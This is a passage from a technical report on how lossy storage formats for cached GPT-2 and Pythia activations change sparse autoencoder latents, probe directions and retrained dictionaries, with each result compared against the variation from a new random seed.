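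The runner-up is the latent with the highest score outside the top $k$. Yeung defines an active latent's margin as its score minus the runner-up's. In the example, A has a margin of 3.8 and B has a margin of only 0.1. If $j$ is the runner-up, latent $i$ falls below it when

$$(w_j - w_i) \cdot e > z_i - z_j.$$

In the same way, a silent latent drops in when its score rises above that of the weakest active latent.

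The margin idea is older than SAEs. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proves a related result for the LASSO, an earlier method of finding sparse combinations. If certain dictionary entries are inactive by a wide enough margin, they stay inactive after a small change to the dictionary. Compressing a cache changes the input instead of the dictionary.

Scores on either side of the cutoff can be very close. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained an SAE with 256 active latents on a one-layer language model and found a median gap of 0.0001 between the 256th and 257th scores, on activations scaled down by a factor of about 25. Even a very accurate storage format may therefore change which latents are active at some tokens. The latents that switch are the weakest active ones, so a latent's correlation falls noticeably only if much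 of its activity lies close to the cutoff.

### How well margins predict the damage

Yeung tested this explanation by predicting each latent's disagreement, $1 - r$, from its margins on uncompressed activations and the second moment of the error, $\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]$, which measures how large the error tends to be in each direction. The prediction did not use the errors on individual tokens and treated the error as Gaussian noise. Under that assumption, a latent whose margin is twice the typical error in the gap between its score and the runner-up's has about a 2% chance of falling below the runner-up.

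For the 11 formats whose errors resemble noise, the predicted and measured disagreements had a median rank correlation of 0.98. Yeung had decided in advance that a correlation of 0.5 would count as explaining the disagreements. The best single statistic about a latent, chosen from its firing rate, mean activation and peak activation, reached a median of 0.83, and the margin model beat it for all 11 formats. Fp16 had the weakest fit, at 0.74, perhaps because it causes so little disagreement that there is hardly anything to rank.

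The margin model also fits less well when a format removes part of the signal. Naive int4 rounds many ordinary channels to zero, so the error in each of those channels is the original value with its sign reversed, rather than independent noise. The rank correlation was 0.86 for naive int4, 0.88 for PCA and 0.61 for random projection. For naive int4 and random projection, the best single statistic predicted the damage slightly better than the model did.

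Switching still accounts for most of the error from naive int4. For latents with correlations of 0.9 or less, Yeung measured how much of the squared error came from tokens where the latent was active on only one of the two versions. The median share was 84% for naive int4, 57% for random projection and 46% for PCA. Under PCA, changes in the strength of latents that stayed active contributed about as much error as switching.

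Evidence from paraphrasing, a different kind of disturbance, also supports the margin explanation. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded which latents stopped activating when texts were paraphrased. Its main test used a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents and 128 active per token, trained on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 for 10 million tokens. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

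They also scored how well margins separate the activations that disappear from those that remain, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.73 at layer 8 and 0.84 at layer 6, the layer Yeung used. A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning as well as the wording, so some latents may have been correct to switch off.

Huang and colleagues found that the gap between the last score selected and the next tends to be smaller when $k$ is larger. It was below 0.01 for 10% of tokens at $k = 32$, 27% at 64 and 54% at 128. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Yeung's frozen-dictionary results are for $k = 32$, so the same rounding error might cause more switching in the Qwen SAEs, which have 50 or 100 active latents. But the latents at the cutoff are also weaker when $k$ is larger, which would limit the effect on correlation.

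A latent's highest scores usually come with wide margins, so its strongest examples should be the last to drop out. Weak examples are more at risk, which matters because Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a broad sample cover a latent's activity better than those based only on its strongest examples. Yeung measured correlation across all tokens but did not report how many of each latent's top examples stayed the same in this test.

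### Linear probes on compressed activations

Besides an SAE, a linear probe can also read a cache. A linear probe is a simple classifier for a single property, such as whether a film review is positive. It learns a direction in activation space and classifies each text by how far the text's activation vector points in that direction.

Yeung trained probes on compressed GPT-2 activations to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and the topic of news stories (AG News). He compared each probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on the original activations, and measured the cosine between the directions the two probes learned. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

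| Storage format | SST-2 accuracy change (points) | SST-2 cosine | AG News accuracy change (points) | AG News cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | +0.1 | 1.000 | −0.01 | 1.000 |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| int4, standardized and rotated | +0.1 | 0.949 | +0.04 | 0.968 |
| int4, with 16 channels in fp16 | −0.8 | 0.778 | −0.2 | 0.937 |
| naive int4 | −6.1 | 0.489 | −5.5 | 0.524 |
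| PCA to 256 dimensions | −0.5 | 0.500 | −1.6 | 0.547 |

Probes also vary when they train on different samples of the same data. Across seven resamplings, accuracy typically moved by 0.8 points on SST-2 and 0.2 on AG News, and the average cosines were 0.80 and 0.77. Naive int4 did far more damage than resampling on both tasks. The int4 format with 16 channels in fp16 narrowly failed on SST-2 because its cosine of 0.778 was below the lowest resampled value, 0.788. The same format kept 99.9% of live latents above 0.9 in the frozen-dictionary test, so a format can pass one test and fail the other.

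PCA kept its SST-2 accuracy within the normal variation even though the probe's direction changed greatly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer a result that may explain this. They studied probes that predict a number, and calculated how much weight such a probe puts on each principal direction $v$:

$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activations along $v$ and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Without regularization, dividing by a small variance can produce a very large weight.

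Suppose a probe predicts a target with a variance of 1. A high-variance direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target, so its weight is 0.05 and it explains 25% of the target's variance. A low-variance direction has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01 with the target. Its weight is 1, twenty times larger, but it explains only 1% of the target's variance. The probe therefore points almost entirely along the low-variance direction. PCA would discard that direction, which would turn the probe by nearly 90 degrees but barely reduce its accuracy.

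A changed direction is therefore weak evidence that PCA removed something the model uses. When Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, the unregularized probe's direction had almost no effect on the model's answers. However, their derivation covers numerical targets, and Yeung's probes predict categories. On AG News, PCA also reduced the probe's accuracy by 1.6 points, well beyond the variation from resampling, so it did remove information the probe needed.

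### Comparison with plain distance

The frozen-dictionary test ranks storage formats in nearly the same order as retraining does, but so do measures that need no SAE. Yeung compared 15 conditions at GPT-2 layer 6: 14 storage formats and one cache computed with a lower-precision forward pass. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.982 for both the frozen-dictionary test and the average cosine between original and decoded vectors, and 0.979 for relative L2 distance. At each of the two Pythia sites, all three measures ranked the five formats in the same order as retraining.

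This similarity is unsurprising when errors spread fairly evenly over all directions, since a longer error vector then shifts every latent's score more. The measures can differ when a format concentrates its error in some directions. For example, PCA has a smaller L2 distance than naive int4 but does more harm in retraining. The mean frozen correlation ranks the two correctly, at 0.810 for PCA and 0.840 for naive int4. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.9 ranks them incorrectly, at 37.2% for PCA and 36.7% for naive int4.

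The frozen test also gives a separate result for each latent, unlike L2 distance. A researcher who cares about 20 latents can check those 20 before compressing everything. For GPT-2 small, a test sample of 500,000 tokens takes only 1.5 gigabytes in fp32.

But a high frozen correlation does not mean that a new SAE trained on the compressed data will match the original dictionary. Standardized and rotated int8 had a mean frozen correlation of 0.9992 at all three sites. SAEs retrained on that format had 54% agreement with the original dictionary at GPT-2 layer 6, 43% at Pythia layer 8 and 38% at Pythia layer 16.

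## How much does a retrained dictionary change when the data barely change?

An agreement of 54% seems low for an 8-bit format whose rounding error is about half a percent. The fp16 result seems even stranger, because the existing SAE's latents behaved almost identically on fp16 activations, but when Yeung trained a new SAE on those activations, only 60.6% of the original live latents reappeared.

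That could mean fp16 rounding destroys two latents in five, or that SAE training rarely produces the same dictionary twice, whatever the data. To tell which, a researcher has to know how many latents reappear when training is repeated with nothing changed, and how many reappear when only the random seed changes.

### The ceiling and the seed floor

All the caches come from one fp32 master copy, so two SAEs trained with the same seed differ only in how the storage format rounded their training data. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each TopK SAE ($k = 32$) trained for 8,000 steps on batches of 4,096 tokens. That makes 33 million token-visits, or about 1.6 passes over a cache of 20 million tokens. Yeung then ran the original and retrained SAEs on 500,000 new tokens, in fp32 for both, and computed

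$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{i \in L} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j r_{ij} > 0.9\right],$$

where $L$ is the set of live latents in the original SAE and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between original latent $i$ and retrained latent $j$. Each latent has 12,288 chances to find a match, but luck plays almost no part. A control that shuffled the candidates while preserving which of them activate together raised agreement by at most 0.06 percentage points.

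Retraining on identical bytes with the same seed gave 100% agreement on both an Apple laptop and an Nvidia A100, so any drop in agreement at a fixed seed comes from the data. Changing the seed reduced agreement to 23.0%, averaged over three pairs of SAEs, which is the seed floor.

A new seed changes both the starting weights and the token order. When Yeung changed only the starting weights, agreement was 23.3%, so changing them is enough to cause the whole drop. Pythia-1.4B, with 24.6 million token-visits per SAE, had lower floors of 15.7% at layer 8 and 18.4% at layer 16.

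### Smaller and smaller changes

Fp16's 60.6% lies between these limits. To test how much of the loss comes from the size of the rounding error, Yeung made far smaller changes to the cache and retrained each time with the same seed. Yeung added random noise to every value in some runs, and in others moved a few values by the smallest step fp32 allows, about 0.0000002 for a value near 3.

| Change to the GPT-2 cache | Relative L2 error | Agreement |
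|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% |
| smallest step, 1 value | $6 \times 10^{-15}$ | 99.98% |
| smallest step, 77 values | $6 \times 10^{-15}$ | 69.9% |
| smallest step, 15,335 values | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | 70.5% |
| noise in every value | $10^{-7}$ | 66.0% |
| noise in every value | $10^{-5}$ | 61.8% |
| noise in every value | $10^{-4}$ | 60.6% |
| fp16 rounding | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 60.6% |
| noise in every value | $10^{-2}$ | 51.2% |
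| new seed, same data | 0 | 23.0% |

Changing 15,335 of the cache's roughly 15 billion values, about one in a million, by the smallest possible step caused a drop of 29.5 points. That is three quarters of the 39.4-point drop caused by fp16, although the overall error was about a hundred million times smaller. Two repeats with different random values gave 69.7% and 71.6%.

When changes to the data are tiny, their size also has little effect on agreement. Increasing the noise a thousandfold, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, lowered agreement by only 5.4 points. fp16's errors do not appear to be especially harmful, since random noise of a similar size lowered agreement just as much. Error size matters much more for the coarser formats, and agreement falls to 15.6% for naive int4.

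The cutoff of 0.9 makes all these losses look more final than they are. Here is the same comparison at other cutoffs:

| Minimum correlation | Smallest step, one value in a million | Noise of $10^{-7}$ | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 83.8% |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 88.3% | 59.4% |
| 0.9 | 70.5% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| 0.95 | 52.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.99 | 15.1% | 12.2% | 0.8% |

About two thirds of the latents counted as lost after the one-in-a-million change still have a match above 0.7, so they shifted rather than vanished. For fp16, agreement at 0.7 is about 86%. But only 15% of latents return nearly unchanged, with a match above 0.99, after the one-in-a-million change, even though that change is far too small to affect any individual reading.

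### When the change reaches training

Changing one value led to a loss of 0.02 points, while changing 77 led to a loss of 30. The number of changed values might explain the difference, but so might the point in training at which they first appear.

Yeung tested whether the timing of the noise matters by rerunning the original training alongside several copies. Each copy received noise of relative size $10^{-7}$ in a single batch and otherwise trained on the same batches as the original. The copy that received noise at step 0 finished with 64.7% agreement, close to the 66.0% for an SAE with noise in every batch. The copy that received it at step 4,000, halfway through training, finished with 99.9%. Noise at step 6,000 or later did not reduce agreement.

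A late change has less time to grow, but this only partly explains why its effect is smaller. Two thousand steps after the disturbance, the decoder of the copy disturbed at step 0 differed from the original by 23% of the original's size. The copy disturbed at step 4,000 differed by 4.5% after the same number of steps.

Timing also affects how to interpret the 99.98% result. Yeung replayed that experiment and found that the altered value entered training at step 112 and again at step 4,970, on the second pass through the cache. The first entry changed the weights, but by step 130 they matched the original bit for bit again, and they still matched at every logged step until the second entry. The lasting effect therefore probably came from the late change, and the experiment can't show how much a single early change would matter.

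With 77 altered values, one appears about every 63 steps during the first pass, so one almost certainly appears early. That may be why altering 77 values changed the dictionary as much as altering 15,335. The outcome also depends on chance, because rounding often cancels the effect of such a small change. Yeung tried 200 random single-value changes at step 0, and only 58% of them altered the weights after one step.

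The timing evidence is thin because it comes from one seed, with one run for each step, and Yeung tested nothing between steps 0 and 4,000. The first batch also sets the starting value of the decoder's bias, so part of the loss at step 0 may come from a slightly different initialization. He had planned a smaller change, one step on one value of the first batch, but it disappeared in rounding, and he revised the plan after seeing some early results.

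There is similar evidence from image classifiers. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of classifiers that were identical except for one small change to the weights. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) found a similar sensitivity but different timing. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of an image classifier by one bit. The resulting networks classified 10.6% of test images differently from one another, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. Linear models showed no such effect, but networks with one hidden layer did, and an SAE has one hidden layer.

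When Summers and Dinneen let the randomness differ only after 50 of 500 training epochs, however, the final networks varied almost as much as when it differed from the start. Their runs received different randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. An SAE that changes little after one late disturbance might still be altered by thousands of them.

A one-bit change made these classifiers vary about as much as a new seed did, but agreement between Yeung's SAEs was still 66% to 71% after tiny changes, far above the floor. Starting from the same weights seems to keep many latents in place even after the training paths separate.

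### Instability across seeds

The low seed floor fits earlier findings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in identical order and changed only the starting weights. They matched each pair's latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

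The two SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens from Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

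Yeung's 23.0% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's result. When he matched all latents by their weights, much as Paulo and Belrose did, 30.6% had a partner, roughly half the share in their GPT-2 SAEs. The two studies differed in SAE width, training length and exact matching rule, so the gap can't be attributed to any single cause.

Training length probably accounts for part of it. Yeung's floor rose to 33.3% at 98 million token-visits and 42.3% at 328 million. Training on new text instead of repeated text gave almost the same floor at 98 million visits, 33.4%, so repetition probably didn't cause the rise up to that point. The floor also depends on sparsity. At the basic budget, it was 28.6% with 16 active latents per token and 14.7% with 64.

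Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They paired the latents of TopK SAEs trained on 500 million tokens from Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80. But an average can be fairly high even when few matches pass a strict cutoff. In Yeung's GPT-2 SAEs, a live latent's best match in an SAE trained with another seed had a mean correlation of 0.721, and only 23.0% of those matches exceeded 0.9.

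Even after very long training, some latents rarely reappear when an SAE is retrained from different starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different starting weights, each on a billion tokens. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The share of these rarely reappearing latents fell with more training but levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

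Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the same study, only 0.3% of the latents in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty were in that unstable group, but this SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

### Have the lost latents gone?

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE doesn't capture what it represented, or because the new SAE divides the same region of activation space differently. Suppose the original dictionary has two latents at right angles, and the new one has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees within their plane. Neither old direction has a close match, since the cosine between any old and any new direction has an absolute value of 0.71. But a weighted sum of the two new directions reconstructs either old one exactly.

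Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in the unstable latents as a group. Although individual unstable latents almost never reappeared, their directions together filled a smaller part of activation space than those of the stable latents, and this part was largely the same in every SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to show that the mechanism works. The data came from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 could point anywhere and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe the same plane. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real SAE arises this way.

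Reconstruction error isn't always enough to determine which latents correctly describe an input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can satisfy the same bound on reconstruction error while activating different latents for the same input.

Massive activations create the same ambiguity. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, with importance measured by how much prediction error rises when a latent is set to zero. They traced this to the single direction that carries most of the variance. An SAE can rebuild a vector along that direction with one latent, or with several tilted latents whose perpendicular components cancel, and TopK training doesn't favor either solution. When they added a penalty on activation size, which is larger for tilted latents,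 the share of the top 50 with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

Yeung looked for redivision in his own SAEs. He fitted a weighted sum of four latents from the retrained SAE to each original latent, choosing the four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. He counted the original latent as recovered if the sum explained more than 81% of its variance on new tokens, equivalent to a correlation of 0.9.

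| Cause of the loss | Agreement with one partner | With four partners | Lost latents recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest step, one value in a million | 70.4% | 74.0% | 13.2% |
| fp16 | 60.1% | 65.6% | 14.0% |
| new seed | 22.9% | 33.2% | 13.5% |

Across these changes and standardized 4-bit storage, four partners recovered 12% to 15% of the lost latents, while four random partners recovered at most 0.12%. So some of the lost latents have split into a few recognizable pieces, but most have not. Yeung had decided before the test that the one-in-a-million change would count as a pure redivision only if it reached 95% with four partners, and it reached 74%.

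Results for larger groups of latents agree better with Gerasimov and colleagues' account. Yeung measured how well the 64 main directions among the lost latents' decoder vectors described the unmatched latents in the new SAE. In every condition except naive int4, they did so 88% to 93% as well as they described the lost latents. Random directions did 26% to 33% as well. The new dictionary seems to cover much the same subspace but to combine the directions in ways that a few latents can't reverse.

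A tiny change in the data, fp16 rounding and a new seed displace very different numbers of latents, but the displaced latents are recovered at similar rates. This similarity gives Yeung a reason to use the seed floor as a unit for comparing storage formats.

### Which latents come back

Of the 4,860 live latents in Yeung's original SAE, 774 also appeared in both of the SAEs he trained with other seeds. After retraining on fp16 activations, 741 (95.7%) of these seed-stable latents reappeared, compared with 54% of the others. Only 33 of the about 1,900 latents that did not reappear were seed-stable.

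A researcher can use a single SAE to partly predict which latents are stable. Yeung's predictor used how often a latent activates, its mean activation and its peak activation. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor fitted this way to seed stability also predicted which latents survived fp16 rounding, scoring 83%. This is further evidence that rounding and reseeding displace the same kinds of latents.

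The best single predictor of whether a latent reappears in the retrained dictionary was its TopK margin relative to its activation, which reached 73%. Latents that activate strongly and clear the TopK cutoff easily tend to reappear.

Theories of sparse dictionary learning had suggested other causes of instability. Two latents that usually activate together, or that point in similar directions, should be easy to mix up and therefore unstable. Yeung found neither effect, and the weak relationships he saw were the opposite of those predicted.

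Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also found this opposite relationship, in a much stronger form, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Latents in crowded regions of the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones, which the researchers had not expected. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on Pythia-70M for a billion tokens, and measured each latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This average ranked stable latents above unstable ones 82% of the time.

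For GPT-2 small, Lim and colleagues used the same layer and dictionary size as Yeung, but trained on 500 million tokens with twice as many active latents per token. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other seeds. Under this rule 57% of latents were stable, compared with 16% under Yeung's stricter rule after much less training. Crowding was again their best single predictor of stability, at 70%, but they excluded latents that matched in only one of the two seeds from the prediction task, which makes stable and unstable latents easier to separate.

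Lim and colleagues compared activations on Pythia-70M to test whether crowded latents match only because more directions lie close to them. Stable latents and their matches activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations of 0.03 or less, so the matches are real. This doesn't rule out redivision among the latents that fail to match, where Gerasimov and colleagues see it.

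How often a latent activates is a less reliable guide to whether it stays similar after retraining. Song and colleagues found that matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 if they rarely activated and 0.96 if they were among the most active. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Lim and colleagues, which exclude latents with fewer than 100 activations, frequency predicted this no better than guessing.

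Seed stability is also an imperfect sign of importance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents and found that removing stable ones harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents often responded to surface patterns, such as words starting with "Tor". But the top few dozen latents in Delisle and Tan's importance ranking were mostly unstable. The two results are compatible because random samples would rarely include latents from such a small group.

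### Is 60.6% alarming?

When an SAE is retrained on activations stored in fp16, about the mildest compression anyone would use, roughly 1,900 of 4,860 live latents have no close match. A researcher who has labelled one SAE therefore can't carry all the labels over to a replacement trained on a compressed copy of the same data. Even with a looser cutoff of 0.7, about 14% of latents have no match. With ten times the training budget, agreement for fp16 fell to 50.6%.

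But little of this seems specific to fp16. A far smaller disturbance causes three quarters as much loss, and random noise of similar size causes just as much. The latents that disappear are overwhelmingly ones that a new seed would also have displaced. Yeung warns against subtracting 29.5 points from 39.4 and attributing the other 10 to fp16, because the two kinds of loss need not add up. The lower figure at ten times the training budget must also be compared with its floor, which had risen to 42.3%, so longer training brought the fp16 result closer to what a new seed gives.

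For someone choosing a storage format, the second reading is more useful. Even with the cache in fp32, retraining reproduces a dictionary exactly only if the seed, token order and arithmetic are also identical, and the arithmetic often isn't. Many GPU libraries sacrifice exact repeatability for speed, and Summers and Dinneen found that the resulting differences in arithmetic alone made image classifiers vary as much as new starting weights did. Two SAEs trained with such a library on the same fp32 file could differ by about as much as Yeung's SAEs did after his tiny changes, even without compression.

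## Which storage formats alter a dictionary more than a new random seed does?

On GPT-2 small, naive int4, PCA to 256 dimensions and random projection to 256 dimensions change the dictionary more than a new seed does. The other formats Yeung tested change it less. Yeung divides each format's agreement by the seed floor, which is 23.0% here, and calls the format viable if the result is above 1. This means that retraining on the compressed cache recovers more of the original latents than retraining on the uncompressed cache with a new seed.

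These results are for layer 6 and TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, trained for 33 million token-visits:

| Storage format | Bytes per token | Agreement | Multiple of the seed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 60.6% | 2.63 |
| bf16 | 1,536 | 55.6% | 2.42 |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 53.8% | 2.34 |
| naive int8 | 772 | 46.6% | 2.02 |
| int6, standardized and rotated | 580 | 45.9% | 2.00 |
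| naive int6 | 580 | 38.0% | 1.65 |
| standardized int4 | 388 | 38.0% | 1.65 |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 388 | 37.7% | 1.63 |
| int4, with 16 channels in fp16 | 412 | 37.6% | 1.63 |
| naive int4 | 388 | 15.6% | 0.68 |
| PCA to 256 dimensions | 512 | 7.8% | 0.34 |
| random projection to 256 dimensions | 512 | 2.8% | 0.12 |

Most rows show the result of a single run. For the formats Yeung ran with three seeds, agreement varied by up to 1.1 points either way, so he treats single runs within 2 points of each other as tied.

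File size alone poorly predicts how much a storage format alters the dictionary. Standardized int4 ties with naive int6 while using a third fewer bytes, and standardized and rotated int6 ties with naive int8 while using a quarter fewer. Standardizing therefore saves about two bits per channel at this site. PCA uses a third more bytes than standardized int4 but recovers only a fifth as many latents.

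Bf16 rounds more coarsely than fp16, which lowers agreement by another five points when the original activations are in fp32.

### The same formats on Pythia-1.4B

Yeung repeated the test at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$. Each SAE trained for 24.6 million token-visits, with one run per format. The table leaves out fp16, which stores these activations exactly.

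| Storage format | Layer 8 agreement | Multiple of floor | Layer 16 agreement | Multiple of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int8, standardized and rotated | 43.0% | 2.73 | 38.4% | 2.09 |
| naive int8 | 32.9% | 2.09 | 27.7% | 1.51 |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 25.8% | 1.64 | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| naive int4 | 2.8% | 0.18 | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| new seed, uncompressed data | 15.7% | 1 | 18.4% | 1 |

The formats rank in the same order as on GPT-2, but naive int4 does far more harm, as the frozen-dictionary test had suggested. At layer 16, only about 60 of the 7,088 live latents have a match in the retrained SAE.

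Nobody could have predicted the 0.05 from GPT-2's 0.68. The multiples for the viable formats also vary between sites, but less. At layer 16, int4 with standardization and rotation ties with naive int8, which takes twice the space.

### How much standardizing repairs

Naive int4 fails because a few outlier channels set the rounding step for the whole token. Standardizing each channel before rounding removes most of the problem. On GPT-2, it raises agreement from 16.0% to 38.0%, averaged over three seeds, without changing the file size.

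Adding a random rotation gives 37.7%, so rotation has no detectable benefit once the channels are standardized. Yeung tested standardizing without rotation only on GPT-2, so the Pythia results don't show how much each step contributes.

Keeping the 16 largest channels in fp16 works about as well as standardizing but takes slightly more bytes. It recovers 91.2% of the 774 seed-stable latents, compared with 88.8% for standardized and rotated int4, a difference of about 19 latents.

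The repair is incomplete. Even the smallest changes to the data reduce agreement to between 66% and 70%, so a lossy format is unlikely to do much better. Agreement for standardized int4 is about a third of the way from the seed floor to that level, and for standardized and rotated int8 about two thirds. Four-bit rounding still displaces many latents that a trivial disturbance would leave in place.

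The result for naive int4 doesn't depend on the 0.9 correlation cutoff. Yeung tried five cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.95 at all three sites, and naive int4 was below the floor every time. On GPT-2, its multiple was 0.83 at the loosest cutoff and 0.61 at the strictest.

Yeung found one group of latents that naive int4 storage preserves about as well as a new seed does. Of the 774 latents with the highest peak activations in the original GPT-2 SAE, 43.8% reappeared after naive int4 storage and 42.1% after reseeding. Among the 774 with the highest mean activations, naive int4 was again well below the floor, at 0.69.

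### Which latents each format loses

Viable formats mostly lose latents that a new seed would also displace. This table divides GPT-2's 4,860 live latents into the 774 that are seed-stable and the rest:

| Storage format | Seed-stable latents that reappear | Other live latents that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 95.7% | 54.0% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 94.2% | 46.2% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 88.8% | 28.0% |
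| naive int4 | 58.9% | 7.4% |

Switching from fp16 to standardized and rotated int4 lowers the share of latents kept by 7 percentage points among the seed-stable latents and by 26 among the others. Only 87 of the roughly 3,030 latents lost with this 4-bit format are seed-stable. On Pythia, the format keeps 82% of the seed-stable latents at layer 8 and 83% at layer 16, whereas naive int4 keeps 14% and 5%.

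A high score for stable latents is partly a result of how they were selected, since each had to reappear under two other seeds. Yeung therefore also computed a floor for them using a seed that was not used in the selection. Standardized and rotated int4 scored 1.15 to 1.20 times that floor across the three sites, and naive int4 scored 0.06 to 0.71 times.

The percentages, including the 88.8%, also depend on how stability is defined. When Yeung identified stable latents by comparing weights instead of activations, standardized and rotated int4 still kept more of them (62.9%) than of the others (27.7%).

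### Do the same latents disappear every time?

Suppose a format loses 10% of the stable latents in every run. If each run loses a different 10%, a researcher can train several SAEs and find nearly every stable latent in at least one of them. Extra runs don't help if every run loses the same 10%.

Yeung tested this by training with three seeds on both the original and the compressed data. He then counted how many of the three seeds showed a loss from compression for each of the 774 seed-stable latents. If losses were independent, the share lost under all three seeds would be about the cube of the share lost under any one seed. For standardized and rotated int8, that is $0.061^3$, or 0.02%.

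| Storage format | Lost per seed, on average | Lost in all three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| int8, standardized and rotated | 6.1% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 11.1% | 0.90% | 0.13% |
| naive int4 | 41.0% | 24.2% | 6.9% |

All three formats lose the same latents more often than expected by chance, so each has some systematic effect. That effect is one latent out of 774 for the 8-bit format and seven for standardized and rotated int4. Naive int4 loses 187 latents under every seed.

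That pattern fits how naive int4 works, since rounding ordinary channels to zero removes the same kind of information whatever the seed. Training more SAEs on such a cache would not recover those latents.

### The multiple changes with the settings

A figure such as 1.63 times the floor looks like a property of the storage format, but it changes a lot with the training budget. Yeung retrained the GPT-2 SAEs for ten times as long, with these results (multiples of the floor in brackets):

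| | 33 million token-visits | 328 million token-visits |
|---|---|---|
| new seed, uncompressed data | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| fp16 | 60.6% (2.63) | 50.6% (1.20) |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 37.7% (1.63) | 46.3% (1.09) |
| naive int4 | 15.6% (0.68) | 16.5% (0.39) |

With longer training, agreement for standardized and rotated int4 rose, but its multiple fell because the floor rose faster. Its lead over a new seed shrank from 14.7 points to 4.0. Its deficit against fp16 also shrank, from 22.9 points to 4.3, so precision above 4 bits mattered less.

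Yeung also tracked the 774 most seed-stable latents at each budget. Standardized and rotated int4 kept 88.8% of them at the smallest budget and 94.2% at the largest, while fp16 kept 95.7% at both. The group at the largest budget is more stable to begin with, so Yeung concludes only that the gap between 16 and 4 bits does not widen with training.

Ten times as much training barely improved the results for naive int4. The rounding removed information from the stored data, so more passes over that data can't recover it.

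The multiple also depends on sparsity, mostly because the floor falls by about half as the number of active latents per token, $k$, rises from 16 to 64. Standardized and rotated int8 scores 1.72 times the floor at $k = 16$, 2.34 times at $k = 32$ and 3.23 times at $k = 64$, but its agreement shows no similar rise, at about 49%, 54% and 47%. The format keeps between 93% and 97% of the seed-stable latents at all three settings.

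The multiple also depends on how often a latent must activate to count as live. When the threshold rises from 0.1% of tokens to 2%, the multiple for standardized and rotated int4 falls from 1.63 to 1.13 on GPT-2, where only 201 latents remain, and from 1.41 to 1.06 at Pythia's layer 16, where 73 remain. Latents that activate often also tend to reappear under a new seed, which leaves a storage format less room to do better than the new seed. Of the five thresholds Yeung tried, 0.1% gives this format its highest multiple.

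### JumpReLU dictionaries

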